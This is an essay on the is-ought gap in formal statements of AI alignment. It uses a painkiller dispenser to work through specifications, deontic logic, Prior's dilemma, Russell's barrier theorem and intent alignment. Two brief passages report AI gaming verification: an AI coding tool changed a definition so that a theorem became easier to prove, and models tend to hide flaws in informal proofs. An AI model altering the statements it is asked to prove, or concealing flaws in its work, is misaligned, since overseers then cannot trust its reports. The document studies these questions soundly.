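# The is-ought gap in formal statements of AI alignment

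## What would a theorem that an AI system behaves well have to say?

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or as they ought to act. Most of its evidence comes from tests, in which researchers put a system into many situations and record what it does. Some researchers want proofs instead, because a proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, including those that nobody thought to test. The is-ought gap, also called Hume's law after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, is the thesis that purely factual premises do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be. If the thesis holds, mathematics can establish that an AI system has some property, but the conclusion that the system behaves well needs a further premise about what is good, permitted or required.

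### Theorems and the programs that check them

A theorem is a statement that has a proof, a chain of steps that each follow by a rule of logic from earlier steps or from axioms. Axioms are statements that a theory assumes without proof. Anyone who doubts an axiom used in the proof can also doubt the theorem.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, including those that mathematicians writing on paper would leave to the reader. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and gives its large library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, as the main reason to use it. Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel, a small trusted program at its centre, has checked it. Kernels can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models had become very good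 at finding them. It recommends running proofs through several checkers by different authors. When several such checkers accept a proof, it is reasonable to conclude that the theorem follows from its axioms.

### A dispenser with a proof

For example, a hospital machine might give a patient a painkiller on request. The hospital sets a maximum daily amount, M, say 40 milligrams. The machine's controller keeps a running total, s, of what it has released since midnight. When the patient asks for r milligrams, the controller releases the smaller of r and M − s, the amount left in the day's allowance. At midnight, s goes back to zero.

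The engineers want a guarantee, so they write a specification, a formal statement of the property they will prove. Their specification is that the machine gives a total of at most M each day, whatever sequence of requests it receives. They also need a world model, a mathematical description of the machine's surroundings that the proof assumes. Their model is that the pump delivers exactly what the controller commands, the clock is right, and the drug in the reservoir has the strength on the label.

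The proof takes a few lines. Just after midnight s is 0, which is at most M. Suppose that s is at most M before some request. The machine then releases min(r, M − s), and the new total is

s + min(r, M − s) ≤ s + (M − s) = M.

No request can push the total past M, so the total stays within the limit all day. Any proof assistant would accept this.

The hospital ends up with a fact about the machine, of the same general kind as its weight or power consumption. The words "good", "safe" and "ought" do not appear in the specification, the world model or the proof.

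### From "never exceeds the limit" to "acts as it ought"

The hospital's director would like to conclude that the dispenser acts as it ought, but this does not follow from the proof. The proof does not settle which machines the phrase "acts as it ought" applies to, so we can interpret the phrase as applying to none. Every line of the proof would still be true, but the director's conclusion would be false, so the inference is invalid.

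A bridge principle repairs the argument. This is an evaluative premise that links a factual condition to a value, such as "a machine acts rightly if it never exceeds the safe dose". With M as the safe dose, the argument runs:

1. The dispenser never gives more than M in a day.
2. A machine of this kind acts as it ought if it never gives more than M in a day.
3. Therefore the dispenser acts as it ought.

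The first line is a descriptive premise, which the engineers have proved relative to their world model. The second is the bridge principle, and nothing in the engineering supports it. Even the phrase "safe dose" mixes fact with value. Pharmacologists can measure how often 40 milligrams causes harm, but somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

A theorem that an AI system of any size acts as it ought would need facts about the system, facts about its world, and at least one evaluative premise. Logicians have proved versions of the claim that the evaluative premise is necessary, though there are exceptions.

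The is-ought gap comes from Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. (People often date the passage to 1739, when the first two books came out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* puts the third in 1740.) Hume noticed that writers on morality reason for a while with "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He asked them to explain "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Read strictly, Hume is asking for an explanation, and scholars still argue over whether he thought the step was impossible or just needed an argument that nobody had given.

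In the same pages, Hume wrote that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. An auditor who reads the dispenser's code and logs will likewise find amounts and times. Hume thought the vice lay in the observer's feeling of disapproval. One can reject that theory of morals and still accept the gap, because the gap concerns only which conclusions follow from which premises. Hume was also arguing against a view that would be recognisable today, that morality could be as certain as geometry or algebra. He remarked that none of the philosophers who held it had advanced a single step in the demonstrations.

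In a proof assistant, the bridge principle has to be written somewhere, and some places are easier to inspect than others. The engineers could add it as an axiom. Lean will print the axioms behind any theorem on request. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check on an AI-assisted proof of that hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The same check on the dispenser proof would reveal an evaluative axiom. The engineers could instead write the principle as an explicit "if" in the theorem, where anyone who reads the statement will see it. Or they could define "acts as it ought" to mean "never gives more than M in a day". The director's sentence then becomes a theorem with no extra axiom or "if", and a reader has to open the definition to find the value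 judgement.

### A logic for "ought"

Deontic logic gives structure to "acts as it ought", which so far has been only a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* dates the first significant symbolic attempt to Ernst Mally in 1926, before G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, and describes how early versions grew naturally out of the logic of necessity and possibility. Deontic logic replaces "it is necessary that A" with OA, "it is obligatory that A", and "it is possible that A" with PA, "it is permitted that A". A is permitted exactly when its negation is not obligatory.

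Logicians interpret these operators using possible worlds, the complete ways that things could go. Some of these worlds are ideal. In the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, a world is ideal relative to ours if everything that ought to be the case here is the case there. OA is true if A holds in all the ideal worlds, and PA is true if A holds in at least one.

Four worlds are enough to show how this works for the dispenser. They differ in whether the day's total stays within the limit and whether the machine alerts a nurse.

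| World | Total within the limit? | Nurse alerted? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | best (ideal) |
| w2 | yes | no | best (ideal) |
| w3 | no | yes | next |
| w4 | no | no | worst |

The total is within the limit in both ideal worlds, so O(within the limit) is true. The machine alerts the nurse in w1 but not in w2, so an alert and silence are both permitted and neither is obligatory.

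Stating what the machine ought to do after an overdose requires conditional obligation, O(A given B), which is true if A holds in the best of the worlds where B holds. The best world with an overdose is w3, where the machine alerts the nurse, so O(alert given overdose) is true although O(alert) is false. An ordinary obligation with an "if" inside it, O(if overdose, then alert), would not guide the machine here. No overdose occurs in any ideal world, so this obligation is vacuously true, but so is O(if overdose, then silence). Together they don't settle whether the machine should alert the nurse or stay silent after an overdose.

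All of these verdicts come from the last column of the table, which the facts in the middle columns do not determine. A doctor might hold that a dying patient in severe pain should get more than M on request, and so might rank w3 above w1 and w2. O(within the limit) is then false, even though what happens in each of the four worlds is the same. *Deontic Logic* states that one has to specify the norms to set up a scenario at all. One can then use the logic to derive what follows from the ranking that somebody has supplied.

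In standard deontic logic, a few things are obligatory however the possible worlds are ranked. "The total is within the limit or it is not" is true in every world, including every ideal world, so it is obligatory. Some logicians dislike this result, and *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* sketches a semantics that avoids it. Even if we accept the result, no machine could violate such an obligation, so a hospital learns nothing from being told that its dispenser complies.

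### Three ways a proved safety theorem can mislead

Suppose that the dispenser's proof is correct, several checkers have accepted it, and something still goes wrong.

The world model may be false. For example, the pharmacy might fill the reservoir with a solution of twice the labelled strength, so that the patient receives up to 80 milligrams. The theorem would still hold for the world the engineers described, but that description would no longer match the patient's situation. The remedy is better measurement and checks on the reservoir.

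The formal statement may also differ from what its authors meant. Suppose the controller resets its total at midnight. A patient can take 40 milligrams at 23:50 and another 40 at 00:10, and the theorem still holds because it limits the dose per calendar day. The doctors who set the limit meant any period of 24 hours. The engineers lacked a faithful formalisation, a formal statement that matches the author's meaning. Pure mathematics has the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false, because it quantifies over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would discover the error. The midnight error is worse because the misstated theorem is true, so proving it doesn't reveal the mistake. In *Asking the Right Question*,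 Miranda (2026) judges a wrong statement with a valid proof to be worse than no proof.

Reading the statement can itself be a large job. Xena describes a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and adds that no one had yet come forward to say they had checked all the ones for the exceptional groups. And in a batch of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the main result of the paper at all. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

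The remaining possibility is that the evaluative premise is wrong or disputed, and this is the only one of these failures that is the is-ought gap. Even if the reservoir is correctly filled, the limit covers any 24 hours and the engineers wrote down exactly what the hospital meant, the doctor with the dying patient still objects. That doctor may agree with the hospital about what M does to breathing, how much pain the patient is in and how long the patient has to live. Neither measurements nor a closer reading of the code will settle the disagreement.

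A bad formalisation can be hard to tell from a bad value judgement without asking the hospital what it meant. A dispenser that never releases anything meets the specification, and so by the bridge principle acts as it ought, while the patient lies in pain. If the hospital meant "enough to control the pain, and never more than M", the engineers left out half of the requirement and should put it back. If the hospital meant only the limit, the formalisation is faithful, and the complaint is against the hospital's view of what a good dispenser does.

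### Alignment conjectures for AI provers

Until recently, proofs were so hard to find that most of this was academic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes him as working with the AI model Claude. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once, and by Xena's count around 45% of them included some Lean code. If AI systems can settle questions like these, and other programs can check the answers, it is natural to ask whether they could settle questions about AI alignment in the same way.

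*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that models would soon write near-superhuman proofs in Lean, and that the bottleneck would then shift from solving questions to posing them. It urged alignment theorists to agree on formal definitions in advance and to prepare banks of 100 to 1,000 questions each. It also insisted on formal proofs, arguing that models tend to hide the flaws in informal ones. The post gave the field two or three months to prepare, which was too short, but it was right about the direction.

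A more detailed version is *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding application on the site Manifund. The applicant, a mathematician, would write the definitions, theorems and conjectures by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. A comparison program would then check that the AI had proved each statement as the applicant wrote it, because the applicant has seen an AI coding tool change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. A larger obstacle, according to the application, is that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of "safe".

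The analogy with the Riemann hypothesis fails here because alignment has no vetted formal statement to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify Alpöge's proof in a day partly because the statement to be proved was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *VALG* (2026), which describes a system for machine-learning theory and surveys AI provers, observes that these provers generally take the formal statement as fixed and do not decide whether it answers the researcher's original question. In the discussion of *Why Theorems?*, a defence of theorems in alignment, one participant thought that formulating the right theorem would probably be harder than proving it.

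The Riemann result has not settled how much to expect from automated safety research. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes it as evidence that the plan to automate this research still has a chance, though Snider is thinking more of work such as deciphering the internals of neural networks than of formal conjectures. A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is anything for the automated researcher to find, and guessed that a superhuman alignment researcher would report that alignment, in the sense people need, does not exist.

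Even complete success at proving theorems would leave the evaluative premise unproved. The same participant in the *Why Theorems?* discussion would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about sums of primes, were true. A prover might well settle the conjecture, but that would not establish the "safe if and only if" claim, which includes a bridge principle wherever "safe" carries a judgement about acceptable harm. Miranda is more hopeful than most about how much a formal language can express, and sees no reason in principle to exempt feelings, values or even love. Even if that is right, and someone can write "the machine ought to respect the patient's wishes" in Lean without losing any of its meaning, Lean can also express the negation, and a person still has to choose which to assume.

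## Can logic alone take an argument from facts to values?

The simplest form of Hume's law is that every sentence is either factual or evaluative, and that consistent factual premises never entail an evaluative conclusion. The premises must be consistent because contradictory premises entail everything. The logician Arthur Prior refuted this form in 1960 with arguments that need little more than the words "or" and "not". Logicians have since proved several narrower versions, which are still obstacles to a purely factual proof that the dispenser acts as it ought.

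### Prior's dilemma

Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a 2023 book by the logician Gillian Russell, boils Prior's case down to two arguments about tea. Tea-Drinker 1 runs:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Tea-Drinker 2 runs:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
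3. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An "or" sentence is true whenever either half is true, and if one half of a true "or" sentence is false, the other must be true.

The law fails whether we classify the "or" sentence as evaluative or factual. If it is evaluative, Tea-Drinker 1 goes from a fact to a value. If it is factual, Tea-Drinker 2 goes from two factual premises to a plainly moral conclusion.

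Adding a third category for "mixed" sentences does not rescue the law. In *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), a long critical notice of Russell's book, Humberstone points out that the law was supposed to rule out deriving evaluative sentences from any non-evaluative ones, including mixed ones. Humberstone also gives a version of the argument for logicians who distrust the step in Tea-Drinker 2. It assumes that the negation of a factual sentence is factual. Let F be factual and E evaluative. "F or E" follows from F, so the law requires it to be factual. Its negation, "neither F nor E", is then factual too. That entails "not E", which must therefore be factual, and so must the negation of "not E". But the negation of "not E" entails E, so a factual sentence entails an evaluative one, contrary to the law.

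Nobody could use the tea arguments to justify a shooting, because Tea-Drinker 1 has true premises only if tea-drinking is common, and Tea-Drinker 2 only if it is not. But some of Prior's other examples look more like ordinary reasoning. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. A hospital might similarly reason that the dispenser is a medical device, so if medical devices ought to keep a log, the dispenser ought to keep a log, which takes a factual premise to a conclusion containing "ought" twice.

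### Repairs that look at the words

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, showed that Prior's method also works outside ethics. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, yet few people would conclude that zoological claims can be derived from facts about tea. Pigden argues that Prior had found a problem with a much older idea, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in its premises, and that Hume's law is one case of this idea.

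The repair is to define "gives out" precisely. An expression is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when we replace every occurrence of the expression in the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type. "Ought to be shot" is vacuous in Tea-Drinker 1, because the argument would still be valid with "are hedgehogs" in its place. "Ought to be reverent" is vacuous in the argument about undertakers, provided that we replace it in both places. Pigden then proves that logic is conservative, meaning that if a predicate appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous in the conclusion.

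The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a valid argument contains the predicate F only in its conclusion, and that replacing F with some predicate G would make the argument invalid. Then there is an interpretation on which the premises are true and the G-version of the conclusion is false. Now keep that interpretation but let F mean what G means. The premises do not contain F, so they are still true. The original conclusion is now false, so the original argument is invalid, which contradicts the assumption.

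This substitution argument works for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", because there we can reinterpret "ought" like any other word. But deontic logic fixes the meanings of O ("obligatory") and P ("permitted"), and in it "A is permitted" follows from "A is necessary". "Permitted" appears only in the conclusion, yet replacing it with "forbidden" makes the argument invalid.

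Pigden replies that "ought" is not a logical word and that deontic logic is not really logic. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who held that God foreknows everything necessarily. On that view every human act is necessary, including sins, so people ought to avoid some acts that they cannot avoid. Pigden finds it absurd to suppose that logic alone could refute Luther's theology, though he does not defend it. The example works well against the claim that "ought implies can" is true by logic. But giving up deontic logic is a large concession, and most people who work on it have not made it.

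Gerhard Schurz's 1997 book *The Is-Ought Problem* keeps deontic logic and treats O as a logical word. Its main theorem covers a very large family of deontic logics, none of which has a bridge principle, such as "whatever is obligatory is possible", among its axioms. In these logics, if premises without O entail a conclusion containing O, the conclusion is "ought-irrelevant": we can replace whatever is inside the scope of the "ought" with anything else, and the argument remains valid. Tea-Drinker 1 would equally prove that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered. Similarly, if the dispenser gave 38 milligrams yesterday, it follows that it gave 38 milligrams or ought to alert a nurse. It also follows that it gave 38 milligrams or ought never to alert a nurse, so an engineer can't use either conclusion to decide whether it should alert one.

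Schurz separately considered adding "ought implies can" to the logic. Facts then entail some conclusions about what to do, but they also entail that the action in question is performed. So the hospital would never learn from such an argument that it still had something to do.

In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) reach a related result by studying the form that proofs can take. They show that, in a range of deontic logics, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises. Their result does not cover mixed sentences like Prior's, which Schurz's theorem includes.

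Schurz's approach requires first listing the normative words. "Ought" clearly belongs on the list, but people who offer counterexamples to Hume's law often disagree with its defenders about which other words do.

### A barrier made of models

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, sorted sentences by how their truth depends on the ideal worlds, so they needed no list. A model, in the logician's sense, is a complete specification of some possible worlds, what is true in each, which world is actual and which worlds are ideal. A sentence is descriptive, on their definition, if it stays true whenever we change which worlds are ideal. It is normative if it is fragile, meaning that every model in which it is true has some variation in which it is false. (The variations allowed here include adding new worlds as well as changing which ones are ideal.)

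The barrier is then easy to see. In any model where the descriptive premises are true, the normative conclusion is either false or true. If it is false, the argument is invalid. If it is true, the model can be varied until it is false. The descriptive premises should stay true under that change, so the argument is again invalid. Prior's dilemma does not arise, because the "or" sentence is neither descriptive nor normative. In a model where tea-drinking is common, no change to the ideal worlds makes the sentence false, so it is not fragile. In a model where tea-drinking is rare and New Zealanders ought to be shot, such a change does make it false, so it is not descriptive.

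Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised two problems. The smaller is that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", since what is true in all worlds is true in the ideal ones. This is a counterexample to the barrier, because "A is necessary" counts as descriptive and "A is obligatory" as normative. The proof relied on the premises staying true when new worlds are added, and "A is necessary" may not. The example could not arise in Restall and Russell's deontic language, which could not express necessity, but Vranas wanted a law that would hold in a richer language.

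The larger problem is with sentences like "every citizen ought to vote". "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is equivalent to "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", which has the same form as Prior's "or" sentence. It is therefore neither descriptive nor normative, and the law does not cover whether facts entail it. Vranas rightly considers such sentences paradigms of morality. The hospital's bridge principle, "if the dispenser never exceeds M, it acts as it ought", is one of them because it joins a fact to a value with an "if", so a version of Hume's law that does not cover bridge principles is of little use for AI safety.

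Schurz also argued that Restall and Russell's method would not extend to a logic that combines obligation and necessity. They had proved their barriers only for the logic of obligation and the logic of necessity separately, but the more interesting counterexamples to Hume's law mix "ought" with "can" and "must".

### The limited barrier theorem

Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), answers all three objections by changing one definition and adding an exception. The logic has both kinds of operator from the start. A model consists of:

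- a set W of possible worlds;
- a non-empty subset S of W, containing the ideal worlds (Russell calls them "superb");
- one world in W that is actual;
- an interpretation, which gives the truth value of each basic sentence in each world.

OA and PA have their usual meanings, with the ideal worlds given by S. "A is necessary" is true if A holds in every world in W, and "A is possible" is true if A holds in at least one. A set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ if φ is true in every model where all of Γ is true.

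One model is an S-shift of another if the two differ at most in which worlds belong to S. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in some S-shift of that model. Russell calls such sentences breakable. A sentence is fragile if every model in which it is true has an S-shift in which it is false, whereas a breakable sentence needs only one such model. The definition of normative also applies to a set of premises, which is true in a model when all its members are. Every other sentence or set is descriptive.

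"The dispenser ought to alert a nurse" is normative, because adding an ideal world without an alert would make it false. "The dispenser alerted a nurse" is descriptive, because its truth depends only on the actual world. "The dispenser can alert a nurse" is also descriptive, because its truth depends only on W.

The theorem is that a descriptive Γ does not entail a normative φ unless φ is true in every S-shift of every model of Γ.

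To prove this, suppose the "unless" clause does not hold. Then Γ has a model M with an S-shift N in which φ is false. Since Γ is descriptive and true in M, it is also true in N. The premises are therefore all true in N and the conclusion is false, so Γ does not entail φ.

Tea-Drinker 1 falls under the exception. Its premise is descriptive, and its conclusion is now normative because it is breakable in a model where tea-drinking is rare. But tea-drinking is common in every model of the premise, and no choice of ideal worlds makes that half of the "or" sentence false. Tea-Drinker 2 does not need the exception, because its premises are normative. Both are true in a model where tea-drinking is rare and New Zealanders are alive and well in the actual world but shot in every ideal world. If we add the actual world to S, the set of ideal worlds, it is no longer the case that New Zealanders ought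 to be shot. Tea-drinking is still rare, so the "or" premise becomes false. The argument therefore draws a normative conclusion from normative premises, which is consistent with Hume's view.

The theorem also covers an argument that George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". The contrapositive is "what is impossible is not obligatory", which seems to let us infer a conclusion about duty from a fact about ability. One could reply that "not obligatory" only states the absence of a duty and so is not really normative. Russell rejects this reply because the same principles yield "what is necessary is permitted", which contains no negation.

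On Russell's definitions, "A is impossible" is descriptive, because an S-shift does not change W, and "A is not obligatory" is normative. The argument from the first to the second is valid, and it meets the "unless" clause. If A is impossible, A is false in every world in W. S is a non-empty subset of W, so however we choose S, it contains a world where A is false.

### Shifting the ideal worlds under the dispenser

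To apply the theorem to the dispenser, we need a model in which every fact about the dose holds, and a shift that makes "the dispenser acts as it ought" false. Two worlds are enough, and in both the patient is dying and asks for 60 milligrams.

| World | Controller | Day's total | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (actual) | fixed limit of M | 40 mg | severe |
| u2 | a doctor can override the limit | 60 mg | controlled |

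Let L be "the day's total is at most M", where M is still 40 milligrams. We can read "the dispenser acts as it ought" as "what the dispenser does about the limit is permitted", which means that if L then PL, and if not L then P(not L).

If S contains only u1, L is true in both the actual world and an ideal world, so PL is true and the dispenser acts as it ought. If S instead contains only u2, L is still true in the actual world, but the only ideal world has a total of 60 milligrams, so PL is false and the dispenser no longer acts as it ought.

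Nothing in the table has changed. The pump delivered what the controller commanded, the total was 40 milligrams, and the engineers' theorem about controllers with a fixed limit still holds. Every other true sentence that does not contain O or P also stays true, including sentences about what could have happened. Let Γ be the set of all these sentences. Γ is descriptive, the conclusion is normative, and the shift from u1 to u2 shows that the "unless" clause does not hold. Therefore even a complete list of the facts in this model does not entail that the dispenser acts as it ought, and the doctor who thinks that a dying patient should get more than M has made no logical mistake.

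If the hospital adds its bridge principle, "if L, then the dispenser acts as it ought", the argument becomes valid. The principle was true before the shift and is false after it, so it is normative by Russell's definition, as Vranas wanted.

The worlds in this model include one with a different controller. If we had included only the worlds where the engineers' code runs on a sound pump, L would be true in every world and therefore necessary. In this logic whatever is necessary is obligatory, so we could derive that the dispenser ought to stay within the limit only because it cannot do otherwise. By the same reasoning, a machine wired to give a lethal dose every night ought to give one. People who ask whether a machine acts as it ought usually also want to know whether somebody should have built it differently, so W has to contain the alternatives.

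### What facts can prove about obligations

The exception for impossible demands has a practical use. Suppose the hospital requires the dispenser to control each patient's pain and never to exceed M. Pharmacologists then establish that, for one patient, no dose up to M controls the pain in any world the hospital counts as possible. The dispenser is therefore not obliged to do both. In this logic, an obligation to do A and an obligation to do B amount to an obligation to do both, so at least one of the hospital's demands is not an obligation. We can infer from facts alone that the list of demands is wrong, but not which demand to drop, and a shift of S can favour either one.

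Even this modest result depends on Russell's requirement that S be non-empty and contain only possible worlds, to which a follower of Luther would object. Pigden also denies that two conflicting obligations must combine into a single obligation to do the impossible. On that view, the hospital may face a tragic case in which the dispenser fails in a real duty whatever it does. A hospital that uses the argument therefore assumes a particular view of what obligations are like, though one that many people share.

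Other conclusions get through the clause only because they are vacuous. Suppose the dispenser broke yesterday and gave 50 milligrams, which is over the limit. It follows that if it stayed within the limit yesterday, it acted as it ought. This is the bridge principle applied to a single day. The overdose also entails that if the dispenser stayed within the limit yesterday, it acted abominably. Vranas makes the same point with "no one is a citizen", which entails both that every citizen ought to vote and that every citizen ought to murder.

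### Is the "unless" clause too generous?

For descriptive premises, the clause holds exactly when the argument is valid. Leaving the ideal worlds where they are counts as an S-shift, so if the clause holds, φ is true in every model of Γ and the argument is valid. Conversely, if Γ is descriptive and entails φ, then Γ stays true under every S-shift and so does φ, which means the clause holds. Read only as a claim about validity, the theorem therefore reduces to the tautology that facts never entail values unless they do.

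Humberstone seems to have something like this in mind. In the notice, Humberstone warns against saving Hume's law trivially by calling premises factual if and only if they have no evaluative consequences. Humberstone does not accuse Russell of doing this, but has a similar qualm about the "unless" clause. In the book, Russell answers critics who find the theorem too simple by arguing that people without training in logic could always grasp Hume's law, so an easy proof counts in favour of this way of stating it.

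The reply is fair but limited. A better defence is that the theorem describes what the exceptions have in common. If facts do entail a normative sentence, they make it true whichever worlds are ideal. An engineer who claims to have derived an "ought" from a system's design can therefore be asked to show that the conclusion holds under every choice of ideal worlds. A critic can refute the derivation by finding one choice that makes the conclusion false while the facts stay the same, and two worlds were enough to do this for the dispenser.

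Humberstone's other complaint is that Russell's book classifies premises as a set. "Tea-drinking is common, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative alone but descriptive when paired with "tea-drinking is common", because the two together stay true however S shifts. Humberstone thinks this changes the thesis that Prior attacked, which concerned the premises one at a time. That seems historically right, but it does little to weaken the theorem. If every premise is descriptive by itself, all of them stay true under every shift, so the set is descriptive too. The theorem therefore covers the arguments that Prior's opponents cared about, along with some others.

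Humberstone also discusses an alternative by Toomas Karmo, which does without the clause. Karmo classifies sentences separately for each possible world. A sentence is ethical in a world if changing the moral standard would change whether it is true there. Prior's "or" sentence is true on every standard in a world where tea-drinking is common, so it is ethical only in worlds where tea-drinking is rare. It follows that no valid argument with true, non-ethical premises has an ethical conclusion. Russell objects that a sentence means the same thing in every world, and that its classification should depend on its meaning. But a hospital wants arguments whose premises are true, and Karmo's version may be more convenient for that purpose.

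### Who chooses the permitted shifts?

A more serious worry is that the theorem lets S be any non-empty set of worlds. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), argue that allowing this kind of freedom already assumes one side of a dispute in moral philosophy. They were criticizing Restall and Russell's barrier and a similar one by Daniel Singer, but Russell's later theorem has the same feature.

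They observe that one can prove such a barrier for almost anything. If we pair each possible world with a favourite octopus and add a name for the octopus to the language, then premises insensitive to the choice of octopus never yield a new conclusion that is sensitive to it. We learn nothing about octopuses from this proof, and we learn about ethics from a barrier between descriptive and normative sentences only if the definitions have put the right sentences on each side.

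Some philosophers think that certain moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture someone just for inconveniencing you. On this view, a model whose ideal worlds contain such torture misrepresents what "ideal" means, and we should exclude it. But then no shift can make the claim false, so it counts as descriptive under the definition, which is an odd result for a prohibition on torture. Woods and Maguire find a similar problem with John Searle's view that an obligation follows from the act of promising, and they conclude that logicians cannot settle which models to allow until moral philosophers have done their work.

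Russell anticipated a version of this objection. If we change which models the logic allows, we change which sentences count as normative. The barrier still holds under the new classification, though that classification may be implausible. This seems to concede most of Woods and Maguire's point. The theorem cannot show that the meaning of "ought" has no built-in links to facts, because it assumes there are none beyond those in Russell's semantics.

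The concession matters less for a formal proof about an AI system than it might seem to. Suppose someone believes that "no machine ought to exceed the safe dose" is true by the meaning of "ought". To use this belief in a proof, they have to exclude the models that violate it. In a proof assistant, they do this by writing an axiom, a hypothesis or a definition, which other people can read and dispute.

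### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that values are not facts, or that moral claims are neither true nor false. Pigden, who has a rival proof, explains why in his favourable review of Russell's book. Russell proves the theorem as one case of a general result, which also covers the steps from particular cases to generalisations and from the past to the future. Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all the Cambridge spies did, and in fact Blunt and Cairncross stayed in the West. Likewise, a perfect record up to last night does not entail that the dispenser will keep to its limit tomorrow. Nobody infers from this that generalisations lack a truth value, or that there will be no fact about tomorrow's dose, and the same reasoning is no better when applied to moral claims.

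Pigden had already separated the claim about logic from claims about what exists in a 1989 paper. A naturalist, in Pigden's sense, believes that there are moral truths but no special moral properties beyond the natural ones. They might think that being right is the same as having some natural property, roughly as being water is the same as being H₂O. "The glass contains H₂O" does not entail "the glass contains water" by logic alone, because the inference needs the further premise that water is H₂O. A naturalist can say the same about rightness and accept Hume's law without contradiction.

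Supervenience is the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact. If two hospitals have the same drug, code and patients, and are alike in every other detail, then their dispensers either both act as they ought or both fail to. Some philosophers think this conflicts with Hume's law, because the facts seem to fix the moral verdict. Woods and Maguire show that the two do conflict if we build a strong form of supervenience into the models, since a full description of the facts then entails the verdict. Pigden answers that a conditional of the form "if the facts are like this, then the dispenser acts as it ought" may be necessary, but it is not a truth of logic. Pigden seems to be right, at least for anyone who has to write the proof down. A hospital director can be certain that identical dispensers deserve the same verdict without knowing what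 that verdict is. To deduce it from the facts, the director needs the conditional, which is a bridge principle, as a premise.

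## Can the evaluative premise be defined, derived from agency, or left to a procedure?

The hospital director needs a bridge principle but may not want to defend a moral theory to get one. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several alternatives. The engineers could prove only that the machine does what people want. They could define "acts as it ought" in factual terms, or derive obligations from facts about promising or acting. They could also leave the decision to a procedure that everyone accepts.

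### Proving that a system does what people want

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. The principal is the person whose wants count. Christiano's usual example of failure is a system that pursues paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Intent alignment is a factual property. It depends on what the principal wants, which is a fact about a person's mind, and on what the system is trying to do, which is a fact about how the system works. Neither fact changes when we change which possible worlds are ideal, so the claim that a system is intent-aligned is descriptive in the sense of Russell's barrier theorem. Proving this claim would require precise definitions of "trying" and "wants", and some way to find out what people want, but no evaluative axiom.

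This helps because the director and the doctor with the dying patient could agree on whether the dispenser is trying to do what the director wants, even though they disagree about the right dose. Intent alignment would also make up for some badly written specifications. A dispenser that understood the doctors and was trying to do what they wanted would not give a double dose around midnight.

But if the principal is a nurse who wants to kill a patient, an intent-aligned dispenser tries to help. To get from "tries to do what its principal wants" to "behaves well", we need the premise that systems behave well whenever they try to do what their principals want, and the nurse is a counterexample. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the same point more generally: people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical, so there may be reasons to limit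 their role. We could require the principal to want only permissible things, but then someone has to judge what is permissible. Someone also has to choose the principal, because the patient wants 60 milligrams, the director wants a limit of 40, and the dispenser cannot satisfy both.

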